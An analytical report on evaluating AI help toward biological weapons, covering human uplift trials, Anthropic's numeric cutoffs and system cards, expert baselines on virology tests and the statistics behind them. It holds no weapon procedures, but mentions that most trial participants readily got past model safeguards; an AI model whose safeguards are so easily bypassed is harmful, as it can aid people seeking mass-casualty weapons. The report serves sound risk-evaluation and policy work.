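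The study's design also makes the exact figure less reliable. Forty-seven participants with technical backgrounds worked on the coding problems, and the organisers assigned them to a condition at random. But only ten people, none with a science background, worked on the other six sets of questions, alternating between working with and without AI. On most of these sets only two people attempted each question, so the habits of a few individuals could have had a large effect on the estimate. Still, participants with AI did better on seven of the eight sets, often by a wide margin, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

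The two trials probably disagree because a participant working on a computer can submit the model's answer as their own, while in a laboratory someone still has to carry out the model's advice by hand. In the computer-based trial, about 80 percent of the people with AI asked it for direct answers to key questions, and on many of the question sets the models working alone beat the people using them. The choice of AI models doesn't explain the disagreement, since participants in both trials could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

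The one set on which AI did not help fits this explanation. It was a long virology problem, and the organisers gave both groups the paper it was based on. The AI group scored 0.53 and the other group 0.58. Zhang and colleagues suggest that providing the paper turned a search for information into a reading exercise, which would have removed much of AI's advantage. They also left part of the question out of the participants' instructions by mistake, so this result is weaker evidence than the others.

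In the laboratory, the models often gave wrong advice, so the participants' lack of practical skill was not the only barrier. This finding comes from an analysis of the Boston transcripts by RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, described in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026). The finding matches the results for assembling DNA, where the models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but was no better at asking for the right ones.

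A risk model could use both trials, because a weapons project includes design work that resembles the computer problems and practical work that resembles the laboratory tasks. The large gain on the computer problems would raise the estimated risk despite the small gain in the laboratory. If an attacker must complete both stages, and AI makes success at the design stage 3.5 times as likely but leaves the practical stage unchanged, the overall chance of success is also 3.5 times as high. The practical stage keeps that chance low, but the regulator's limit is on added harm, so she would have to account for the increase.

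### From a trial to an outbreak

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to connect the laboratory trial to real harm. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). The respondents predicted the completion rates for the core tasks before the results came out.

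| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This is a rare chance to check expert judgments of uplift against an outcome. The typical respondent expected AI to more than double the completion rate, and the virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest from the true rates. The three groups were small and the trial could have missed a real effect, so this doesn't prove that specialists generally overestimate uplift, but it is a reason to be cautious about a cutoff based only on their estimates.

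The respondents also estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent. After learning the results of the trial, 65 people answered again, of whom 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2 percent. Parry and colleagues then asked them to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet group succeeded, and the median rose to 0.7 percent.

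If each such outbreak killed 100,000 people, a rise from 0.3 to 0.7 percent would mean 400 extra expected deaths a year. The forecasters do not seem to expect risk to rise in proportion to uplift, since they thought a fivefold uplift would only about double the risk. The regulator is looking for this kind of figure, but it still rests on judgment. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005 percent to 1 percent, a 200-fold range. The range was much narrower in the second survey, after respondents had seen the trial results and each other's forecasts. Some of that agreement may have come from people moving towards the group rather than from better evidence.

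### How quickly results go out of date

The trial ended in August 2025, and the paper appeared six months later. According to METR, four new frontier models were released while the trial was running. By the end of 2026, the models it had tested were well over a year old.

How much this matters depends on why the novices failed. A better model could remove the obstacle if they mostly followed bad advice, but it would not help much if they mostly lacked hands-on skill. The transcript analysis gives some support to the bad-advice explanation, because Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models gave correct advice where the earlier models had recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method. Better advice may still not lead to better results in the lab. In the follow-up survey, forecasters expected only 7 percent of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a repeat of the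 trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030.

Companies can rerun tests on every new model, but a trial takes months. The METR post, by a researcher who helped run the Boston trial, therefore proposes running in-depth trials about twice a year and using them to check the tests run on each release. This would work only if a company could tighten its safeguards after a bad result, which it cannot do once people have downloaded a model's weights. The post also urges companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

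Checking the regulator's cutoff would be harder still. The participants in Boston could switch freely between models, so nobody can match the result to a single test score. To find out whether 60 percent is the right cutoff, she would want separate groups using models that scored, say, 50, 60 and 70 percent. If success stayed as rare as it was in Boston, each group would need hundreds of people.

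### Cost and ethics

The Boston trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year. METR compares this with estimated costs of $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology tests, and considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money. Few companies have run such trials themselves. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared seven AI developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic, which used groups of eight to ten people. The list apparently excludes older trials, since it omits OpenAI's.

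Ethical limits push trials away from the cases that matter most. An independent ethics board approved the Boston protocol, and the organisers kept the tasks biologically unrelated so that completing them all would not produce anything dangerous. An advisory board weighed the risks of publishing the paper beforehand. It included one representative from each of two funders, one of them the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the models in question. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

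Trials of whether AI helps teams of experts design something new would be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, there is no established protocol to grade a new design against, and the results could be dangerous. Yet a skilled team is probably more likely than a beginner to produce a mass-casualty weapon.

### Trials from late 2026, and cyberattacks

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, from July 2026, describes a much larger trial, which randomised 527 teams into three groups. Sixty-seven specialists in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons graded the teams' work without knowing which group it came from. Uplift was below the study's threshold overall but slightly above it for radiological weapons, and biological weapons caused the least concern. Testing whether uplift exceeds a stated amount comes closer to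 answering what a regulator needs to know than testing whether it differs from zero, but somebody still has to justify the amount.

A smaller trial from November 2026 produced a null result that is easy to over-interpret. Before releasing a model called Beam, its developer asked twenty people without a science background to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten had access to Beam and ten to a rival model, Kimi K3. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer could conclude only that neither model gives novices material help.

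Even that conclusion goes too far. The trial had no group without AI, so it could show only whether Beam helps more than Kimi K3, not whether either model helps more than the internet. The sample was also tiny. One person out of ten scoring above zero is compatible with a true rate anywhere from well under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

Published uplift trials for cyberattacks are scarce. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one IT professional who was new to hacking competitions and compared their AI-assisted results with those of competitors in a national contest. The case suggests that AI can help a beginner compete at a higher level, but one skilled participant and no control group are not enough to measure by how much.

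Researchers may have felt less need for such trials because an AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, as tests on the simulated corporate network show. But the experts who estimated AI's value to criminals in the Cybench study disagreed partly about whether many criminals know how to use a language model well. Giving novices a practice network to attack, and giving half of them AI, would test that directly.

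## Where did Anthropic's numeric cutoffs for bioweapons help come from?

A regulator with the result of an uplift trial still has to decide how much help is too much. In 2025 Anthropic said that, for biological weapons, an uplift of 5 times or more would create significant additional risk and an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. It attributed both figures to an analysis of the threat. They are the clearest published case of a developer claiming to base a cutoff on harm.

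### The Opus 4 trial

Both figures appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4. A system card is the report on a new model's testing that its developer publishes at release. The figures belong to a threshold that Anthropic called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon of mass destruction and use it.

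Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a scoring guide that covered the key steps.

| Group | Average score | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
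| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Opus 4's uplift was under 2.8, so its risk was acceptable by the published cutoff. But Anthropic decided the result was too close to the cutoff to rule out ASL-3. It released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the weights. Sonnet 4 kept the ordinary safeguards.

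Anthropic had other reasons for caution. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists, who questioned Opus 4 at length, saw substantially more risk in some parts of the process, and several outside testers found the model qualitatively different from any they had tested before. However, every participant in the trial made critical mistakes. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the stricter safeguards as a precaution. The company was still evaluating whether Opus 4 needed them and might return to the ordinary ones.

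### The missing harm figure

The two figures, 5 and 2.8, first appeared in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, which covers the model before Opus 4. Before the trial described in that card, Anthropic had committed to treating an average score of 80 percent in the group with AI as a sign of ASL-3. It took scores below 50 percent to mean that several key steps were wrong. It then added that "further threat analysis" had suggested the two figures for a "real-world" uplift trial.

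Anthropic considers writing a plan a much weaker test than a real-world trial, since it leaves out hands-on skill, access to materials and the attacker's persistence. It used similar figures for the written trial anyway, to be conservative. The reasoning seems to be that AI helps more with writing a plan than with carrying it out, so a written trial would overstate the real uplift and reach a cutoff meant for the real world too early.

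Neither card's section on biological weapons gives the number of expected deaths that corresponds to an uplift of 2.8, the number of people Anthropic assumed would attempt an attack, or the added risk it was willing to accept. Anthropic wrote in both cards that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift" and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model, which it has not published.

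Anthropic withholds details of its threat models because they might encourage people to attempt an attack. It shares its complete assessment with the outside partners who test its models before release, so a few people may have been able to check the reasoning. But a regulator who used the 2.8 figure would have to explain it in court, and could not do so from the published documents.

The estimate may not have been very firm either. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published in the same month as the Opus 4 card, explained that the company had set no numeric target for how well its safeguards should resist misuse, partly because confident figures for the risk of catastrophe, or for the expected damage, were "not currently feasible". Anthropic was not discussing the 5 and 2.8 figures there, but a model used to decide which uplift is acceptable needs some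 estimate of that kind. Four months later, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledged an internal debate about the size of the risk and about whether anyone could meaningfully estimate it.

The simplest possible risk model shows what is missing. If AI multiplies an attacker's chance of success by u and changes nothing else, then:

added harm = harm without AI × (u − 1)

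An uplift of 2.8 adds 1.8 times the original harm, and an uplift of 5 adds four times. If novices without AI would cause 10 expected deaths a year, a cutoff of 2.8 allows 18 more, and if they would cause 1,000, it allows 1,800 more. To judge whether 2.8 is the right number, the regulator would need to know the starting figure and the limit.

### Could the trial have reached the cutoffs?

Anthropic does not define uplift in the Opus 4 card, but the results match a ratio of average scores. The ratios are 63 ÷ 25 = 2.52 and 42 ÷ 25 = 1.68, and rounding can explain the small differences from the reported figures. On this definition, even if everyone using Opus 4 had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been 100 ÷ 25 = 4, below the upper cutoff of 5. An uplift of 5 is possible only if the control group scores 20 percent or less.

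The card gives an alternative upper cutoff, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, which Anthropic does not define. If it means the difference between the two groups' scores, the group with AI would have had to score 105 percent, which is also impossible. It more likely means the average score of 80 percent from the 3.7 Sonnet trial, which is 3.2 times the control group's 25 percent. The cutoffs that could affect the outcome were therefore about 70 percent for ruling ASL-3 out (2.8 × 25) and 80 percent for ruling it in. Anthropic had chosen the 80 percent separately from the threat analysis that produced the figure of 5.

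A cutoff stated as a ratio also depends on how well the control group does. Opus 4's average of 63 percent would be an uplift of 4.2 against a control group that scored 15 percent but only 1.8 against one that scored 35 percent, even though the model could give an attacker the same help in both cases.

### How certain was 2.53?

With so few people in each group, the true uplift could have been well above or below 2.53. How far depends on the meaning of "± 13%", which the card does not explain. For a ratio of two averages, a rough estimate of the uncertainty is:

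standard error of ln(uplift) ≈ √[(s₁ ÷ m₁)² + (s₂ ÷ m₂)²]

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two groups' average scores, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard errors of those averages. Suppose first that 13 is the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores varied. With nine people in each group, each average has a standard error of 13 ÷ √9, or about 4.3 points. The standard error of the logarithm is then about 0.19, and the 95 percent interval for the uplift is about 1.8 to 3.6.

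If 13 is instead the standard error of each average, the interval runs from about 0.8 to 7.6, and the trial is compatible with both no help from Opus 4 and an uplift well above 5. But this is hard to believe, because individual scores would then have a standard deviation of about 39 points. In a control group that averaged 25 percent, that would require nearly everybody to score close to 0 or close to 100.

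Even the narrower interval extends well past the 2.8 cutoff. If the true uplift had been exactly 2.8, a trial of this size would have produced a result of 2.53 or lower about 30% of the time. Anthropic would have needed roughly 120 people in each group to bring the top of the interval below 2.8. So Anthropic was right not to treat 2.53 as a pass, although it cited the result's closeness to the cutoff rather than the small groups.

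The grading adds more uncertainty, because a fixed cutoff means little if the rubric changes. Anthropic first reported an uplift of about 2.1 for 3.7 Sonnet. After Deloitte updated its rubric, that figure fell to 1.53, while the cutoffs stayed at 2.8 and 5. If the update lowered Opus 4's result in the same proportion, its uplift under the old rubric would have been about 3.5, well above the lower cutoff.

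A rubric score is also different from a chance of success. If a plan had ten steps that all had to be right, and the average score were the chance of getting each step right, the internet group would produce a working plan about once in a million attempts. The Opus 4 group would produce one about once in 100 attempts, an uplift in success of about 10,000 times. Real projects differ because people can notice and correct their mistakes, and a lack of practical skill can cancel out the advantage of a better plan.

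The Boston laboratory trial, in which Opus 4 was one of the available models, was closer to what the cutoffs were meant for. Its interval for the ratio of success rates had an upper end of 2.62, just under 2.8. This somewhat supports Anthropic's view that using the same cutoffs for a written trial was conservative, at least for novices doing harmless tasks with the models of mid-2025.

### Fifty and eighty percent

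Anthropic set a different kind of cutoff for its long virology tasks, in which an AI agent must design a workflow and laboratory protocols by itself. A score below 50 percent rules ASL-3 out, a score above 80 percent counts towards ruling it in, and a score in between calls for more evaluation. The regulator needs two cutoffs of this kind, but Anthropic does not derive the numbers from an estimate of harm in its cards. It had used the same round numbers for the written plans in the 3.7 Sonnet trial, so they are probably a judgment about how much of a plan has to be right.

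| Model | Virology task 1 | Virology task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.5% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 90% |

Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both tasks. Anthropic released it with the ordinary safeguards, partly because its uplift in the written trial was much lower than Opus 4's. From Sonnet 4.5 on, every model in the table scored around 80 percent or higher on both tasks, so the tasks could no longer rule anything out.

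### The later signal at two times

The trial with novices is no longer among the biological tests listed in Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, or among those for Opus 4.5. A likely reason is that Anthropic was already applying the stricter safeguards to its strongest models, so another novice trial would not have changed what it did.

Anthropic's next threshold, ASL-4, concerns substantial help to a state weapons programme with moderate resources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a trial in which people with PhD-level expertise wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Anthropic decided in advance that either of two results would be an important signal of growing capability: an uplift of more than 2 times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18 in the group with AI. The participants, task and threshold all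 differed from those behind the earlier 2.8 figure, so the 2 is not a stricter version of it.

| Model | Average score with AI | Uplift | Critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.3% | 1.32 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 49.8% | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 66.8% | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the signal. The control group in its trial must have averaged about 34 percent, so raising the AI group's average score by one percentage point would have brought the uplift to 2. The result also depended on the time allowed. Participants had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial, and the extra time raised the control group's score as well. Against the control group from the Opus 4 trial, which averaged about 27 percent, Opus 4.5's uplift would have been 2.4. Anthropic was right to compare groups that had the same amount of time, but running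 a longer trial can still move a model across the cutoff.

Anthropic did not think that crossing the cutoff of 2 would have shown that a model was dangerous. It called the cutoffs highly conservative, because a single critical failure would probably ruin a protocol and because the ability to write a protocol may be weak evidence of the ability to carry it out. It also conceded that ruling out ASL-4 was less clear than it would have liked. One reason was that it knew little about state weapons programmes, partly because it lacks access to restricted information. This made it hard to connect a model's abilities to real-world risk.

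Three months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lowered the cutoff for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8 and did not repeat the 2 times signal. Anthropic explained that, after further analysis and advice from experts, it considered 1.8 more representative of the obstacles people meet when they try to carry out a complex protocol.

The explanation is plausible. If the 18 possible failures were independent, a protocol with a 25 percent chance of each would avoid them all about once in 180 attempts. With a 10 percent chance of each, it would avoid them all about once in seven. The new cutoff is therefore much closer to the point where protocols might begin to work. The change did not affect the decision on Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures, more than either cutoff. But Anthropic relaxed the cutoff when the best result so far was 5.8 failures, not far from the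 old cutoff of 4.5. Companies set cutoffs in advance partly to prevent changes like this, and outsiders who cannot see the analysis cannot tell whether this one corrected a mistake or was made for convenience.

A second trial in the same card had no numeric cutoff for uplift. Twenty PhD molecular biologists worked on new biological designs, and those with AI scored about twice as high as those without. Anthropic had said in advance that it would look for a significant difference between the groups and at least some participants who fully succeeded. The expert graders did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed, so the doubled scores did not change the outcome.

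By this time most of the automated tests for ASL-4 were saturated. Anthropic described its remaining cutoffs as a useful reference point and left the decision to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who consider all the evidence. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below ASL-4 based on expert opinion and "quantitative risk modeling", but the card does not include the numbers from that modeling.

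### From cutoffs to an overall argument

Anthropic also rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The process described in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, relies on an overall argument instead of a fixed set of tests. Anthropic regularly publishes a Risk Report covering all its models, and in each new system card it explains whether the new model changes the report's assessment. The evidence can include automated tests, uplift trials and probing by outside experts. Anthropic may skip uplift trials for models that are not its most capable, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

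The thresholds are still defined by what a model can do. A model passes CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe. It passes CB-2 if it could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind. Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. It treats Opus 5 as having passed because Opus 5 is more capable than earlier models that Anthropic already treated that way. Anthropic believes its safeguards make the remaining risk low but not negligible.

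Anthropic's main reason for the change is that once a model has the safeguards a threshold requires, it matters less whether the model has crossed it. This reasoning is sensible for CB-1, and it would have made the dispute over 2.53 and 2.8 mostly unnecessary. But it makes safety depend more on the safeguards, so the regulator would need evidence of how often people get around them. It also doesn't settle what to do about a threshold whose safeguards are not yet in place.

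For CB-2, Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its own Claude Mythos 5. The two did about equally well on automated tests, with Opus 5 slightly ahead on some, but other evidence suggested that Mythos 5 was stronger. Since Anthropic had concluded that Mythos 5 was below CB-2, it concluded the same about Opus 5. An error in the assessment of Mythos 5 would therefore carry over to the assessment of every model that Anthropic compares with it.

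The regulator might still find an overall argument easier to defend than the old numbers. She can give a court her reasons by citing a published argument, but not by citing a figure of 2.8 whose derivation is secret. Outsiders can also criticise a published argument. For example, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* examined the public evidence for Anthropic's finding that this later model does not cross CB-2, and pointed out that the finding depends on evaluations that need a lot of human work. A regulator who doubted the finding would struggle to repeat these evaluations before the next model came out.

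## What does it show when a model beats human experts on a test?

An uplift trial takes months, so developers often give a model and human experts the same test and compare their scores. One of the regulator's reasons for her 60 percent cutoff was that specialists also score about 60. The argument linking this comparison to harm is that novices who try to make a weapon fail partly because they lack a skill that specialists have. If a model matches specialists at that skill, novices who use it may no longer be held back by lacking it, and more attempts will succeed.

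The argument that a model increases expected harm because it beats experts on a test depends on four assumptions. The test must measure a skill needed to cause the harm, and lack of that skill must be what stops novices from causing it. Novices must also be able to get expert-level help from the model, and its advice must make up for their lack of hands-on practice. If any of these assumptions is false, a model could beat every expert on the test and still add little to expected harm.

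### The Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known comparison of this kind uses the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), developed by the nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. Its questions, which combine text and images, are about troubleshooting difficult virology experiments. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it includes every true statement and no false one.

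The virologists who provided the expert baseline answered questions in their own sub-areas and averaged 22.1 percent. Zhang and colleagues report that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

The scoring is strict, so the specialists' average of 22.1 percent is better than it sounds. If every question had five statements and a person judged each one correctly with probability q, independently of the others, the chance of getting the whole question right would be q⁵. A score can therefore be converted into a rough estimate of q.

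| Who | Score | Share of statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | 55% |
| Virologists | 22.1% | 74% |
| Novices with the internet and AI | 27.7% | 77% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | 90% |

The last column is approximate because the number of statements varies and the judgments are not independent. The novices' scores come from Zhang and colleagues' trial, which used 60 questions. Still, the novices with only the internet did little better than random guessing on each statement, while the virologists got about three in four right.

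OpenAI's o3 had beaten most of the virologists by early 2025. The 2026 scores for Anthropic's models come from the company's system cards, except those for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which come from *Section 2*, an online summary of the Mythos Preview card.

| Model | Original version of the test | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.3% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | – |
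| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 56% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59% | 55% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | – | 58% |

According to its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic changed how it runs the test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. The change reversed the order of Opus 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't consider such small differences meaningful, but the version of the test would have determined which model reached a 57 percent cutoff.

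### A cutoff that triggered nothing

In its 2025 system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic set the VCT cutoff at the virologists' score of 22.1 percent. Both models reached it, as had the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Yet Anthropic released Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 with only its ordinary safeguards. It described the test as saturated because even Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the experts.

Anthropic had reasons for not acting on the score. Most of its tests were meant only to rule a threshold out. The other evidence on Sonnet 4 included the lower uplift in the written trial and Deloitte's finding that the model performed about as well as Sonnet 3.7. The Boston laboratory trial later gave some support to Anthropic's decision. But a regulator could hardly use 22.1 percent as a trigger for extra safeguards when the company that chose the figure had not done so itself.

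Matching experts is also a questionable cutoff for ruling danger out. Novices with only the internet scored 5.1 percent, so a model that scored 15 percent would be well below the experts but far above a novice user. If any improvement in troubleshooting helps an attacker, the rule-out cutoff should be close to the novices' score. A cutoff at the experts' score makes sense only if people need expert-level help to get past the obstacle, which would need evidence.

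Suppose the regulator's troubleshooting test were the VCT. A cutoff at the expert average would cover every model in the table, as well as Sonnet 3.7 from early 2025. Her 60 percent cutoff, nearly three times the expert average, would cover none of them. The choice of cutoff would determine which companies had to act, but the expert baseline can't be used to estimate how many deaths either cutoff would prevent.

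### Do the assumptions hold?

A multiple-choice test may not measure the skill a novice needs, because its writer has already noticed the problem, described it and listed the likely causes. A novice working alone in a laboratory has to do all of that. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, gives the example of OpenAI, which made a multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols open-ended so that it would be harder and more realistic. Anthropic plans to drop another of its biology tests, on getting past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, because it increasingly doubts that a good score means the design would work.

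Troubleshooting may not be the main obstacle either, because it only helps once an experiment has gone wrong. Hong and colleagues report that many participants in the Boston trial had difficulty choosing an approach and identifying the right materials, among other problems, before they could start any meaningful work. Experts surveyed for Anthropic generally agreed that hands-on knowledge matters, though some thought people overstate its importance as a barrier.

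Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether novices can get expert-level help from a model. On a test of molecular biology, the AI models alone scored 49 percent and experts scored 33 percent. Novices using the models scored only 25 percent, about half what the models scored alone. The novices beat the experts on the VCT and on a test about human pathogens, where they scored 41 percent and the experts 31. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question, at least three times as long as the experts, which may explain part of the difference.

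Novices also struggle to tell good advice from bad. Those with AI scored about 45 percent on average when they said they were 100 percent confident. When red-teamers probed Mythos 5.1 for dangerous abilities, the model made errors such as getting quantities wrong by a factor of ten. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations tended to catch these errors, while the others carried them forward. Safeguards were less of a barrier, since about 90 percent of Zhang and colleagues' AI group gave no sign of trouble getting past them.

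The Boston trial's null result is a reason to doubt that advice can replace practice in a laboratory, at least when the advice comes from 2025 models. The organisers chose those models partly for their strong results on biology tests. Comparing models with experts gives better evidence about work done on a computer, which needs no manual skill.

### Thirty-three questions about weapons

Another test in the Opus 4 card had 33 questions about biological weapons, written by Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience. In the summer of 2024, three groups answered them: novices with science or engineering degrees, people with a degree in the field, and experts with a PhD in it. Outside experts graded the answers by hand. To reach the cutoff, a model had to match or exceed the experts on more than 80 percent of the questions, which means at least 27.

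Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 outperformed the experts on 17 questions, while the two previous Claude models did so on 18. Anthropic concluded that the new models were well below the level of concern, though it considered the scores unreliable because people had done the grading.

This cutoff is much more demanding than the one for the VCT. A model exactly as good as the experts would beat them on about half the questions, which is 16 or 17 out of 33. If each question were a coin toss, the chance of such a model reaching 27 would be:

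P(at least 27 of 33) = about 1 in 6,000

So a model that only equals the experts would be expected to score 17, and equalling them would be enough to reach the cutoff on the VCT. The calculation ignores ties, which would count in the model's favour. Anthropic does not explain why matching experts is a warning sign on the VCT while the other test requires beating them on four questions out of five. One possible reason is that the model was standing in for a novice with AI help, who would get only some of the model's knowledge. In that case the margin should depend on how much novices lose, which Zhang and colleagues' trial suggests can be about half of the model's score.

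### Designing sequences against 57 people

In 2026, Anthropic used a comparison that is closer to research than to an exam. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics gives participants a set of RNA sequences, each with a score from an undisclosed experiment. They have to predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as highly as possible. The sequences are unpublished, so a model cannot have seen the answers during training.

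Since 2018, 57 people from what Anthropic describes as the leading edge of the American job market for machine learning in biology have taken this test. Anthropic set two benchmarks for models, based on a model's average score over several attempts. The lower benchmark requires beating the 75th percentile of the participants, and the higher one requires beating the best participant. Mythos Preview had passed the lower benchmark by April 2026, according to *Section 2*. In September, Mythos 5.1 passed it on both parts of the test, and its predictions also beat the 90th percentile. One of its eight attempts at the prediction task beat the best participant.

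The higher benchmark, the top human score, depends on how many people have taken the test. If another 57 equally able people took it, there would be an even chance that one of them would set a new record, which would raise the cutoff even though the danger had not changed. The 75th percentile would move much less, so it is a better choice for a rule.

People were told to spend no more than two or three hours on the task. Each model attempt had a graphics processor, one million tokens and up to two hours of tool use. The outside reviewers of Anthropic's finding on Mythos 5.1 object that the comparison was unequal, because they estimate that the people had two to ten times the model's resources. They compare a price of $50 for a million tokens with researcher pay of roughly $150 to $250 an hour. At those rates, two or three hours of human work would cost 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens,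 so the reviewers' lower range presumably allows for other costs.

The objection matters because a model with too small a budget may score well below its real ability, as happened on the simulated corporate network. The reviewers want Anthropic to give the model more computing power, show how its score changes with the budget, or justify the current limit. A curve of score against budget would help the regulator most, because she could set her limit according to what an attacker could afford, without having to decide how many tokens equal an hour of a person's time.

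However, equal spending is not the only fair comparison. This test helps assess whether a model crosses the CB-2 threshold, which concerns whether it could replace scarce specialists. If an attacker cannot recruit one at any price, the model is dangerous even if it costs more than a researcher's salary. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably does not cross CB-2.

Anthropic calls the test a "necessary but insufficient" indicator, and a small experiment in its card for Opus 5 helps explain why. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on the sequence test. Anthropic then gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to plan and run a project to design 30 proteins with a harmless purpose. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, while Opus 5 delivered 17 in one run and none in another, because it kept checking its own work. This is weak evidence because there were so few runs, but it concerns the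 kind of long project that a short test leaves out.

### What makes an expert baseline sound

McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. Reports should also give the uncertainty in the human scores, any differences between the human and model tests, and how the testers motivated people to do their best. Because these rules concern reporting, a developer could follow all of them and still have a poor baseline, but readers could at least see that it was poor.

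The number of experts affects how precise a cutoff can be. In an invented example, McCaslin and colleagues describe 15 experts who average 62 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 51.7 to 72.3. If the regulator's figure of 60 came from a similar group, the true average for specialists could be anywhere from about 50 to 70. She could not show that a model scoring 63 was better than the specialists. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so reducing it from 10.3 points to 3 would take roughly:

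15 × (10.3 ÷ 3)² = about 180 experts

Few specialised fields could supply that many experts. A regulator with a small group should probably define "expert level" as a range of scores instead of a single number.

An expert baseline depends on who was recruited. PhD students and professors would give different baselines, and experts from a single laboratory may share the same gaps in knowledge. Anthropic calls the people who took Dyno's test "candidates", which suggests that many were applying for jobs. Applicants would have had a strong incentive to do well, but the most senior specialists may never have taken the test.

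Experts who are badly paid or rushed score lower, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is. The limit of 15 to 30 minutes on the virologists' questions may have had this effect, whereas the generous human budget on the sequence test would make the model look weaker. Scores also depend on the tools available, which change over time. Somebody who took Dyno's test in 2018 had older software than somebody who took it in 2026, yet both count towards the same percentile.

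Developers' reports often leave out such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with McCaslin and colleagues' standard. All three included several of the recommended details, were inconsistent about many others, and omitted a few entirely. For example, Anthropic's description of the 33 weapons questions gives the three groups' degrees but not how many people were in each group or how much time they had.

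### When every model passes

The VCT can still distinguish between models, since the scores in 2026 ranged from 45 to 59 percent, but the comparison with experts has saturated. Once every leading model beats the virologists' score of 22.1 percent, a rule that applies to any model above that score applies to all of them, and the result of the next test is known in advance. The regulator could just as well require the safeguards for every leading model and save the cost of testing.

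Anthropic already does something close to this for known biological weapons. But a smaller developer that hasn't built the safeguards yet could object that Sonnet 3.7 beat the same experts in 2025 and didn't need them.

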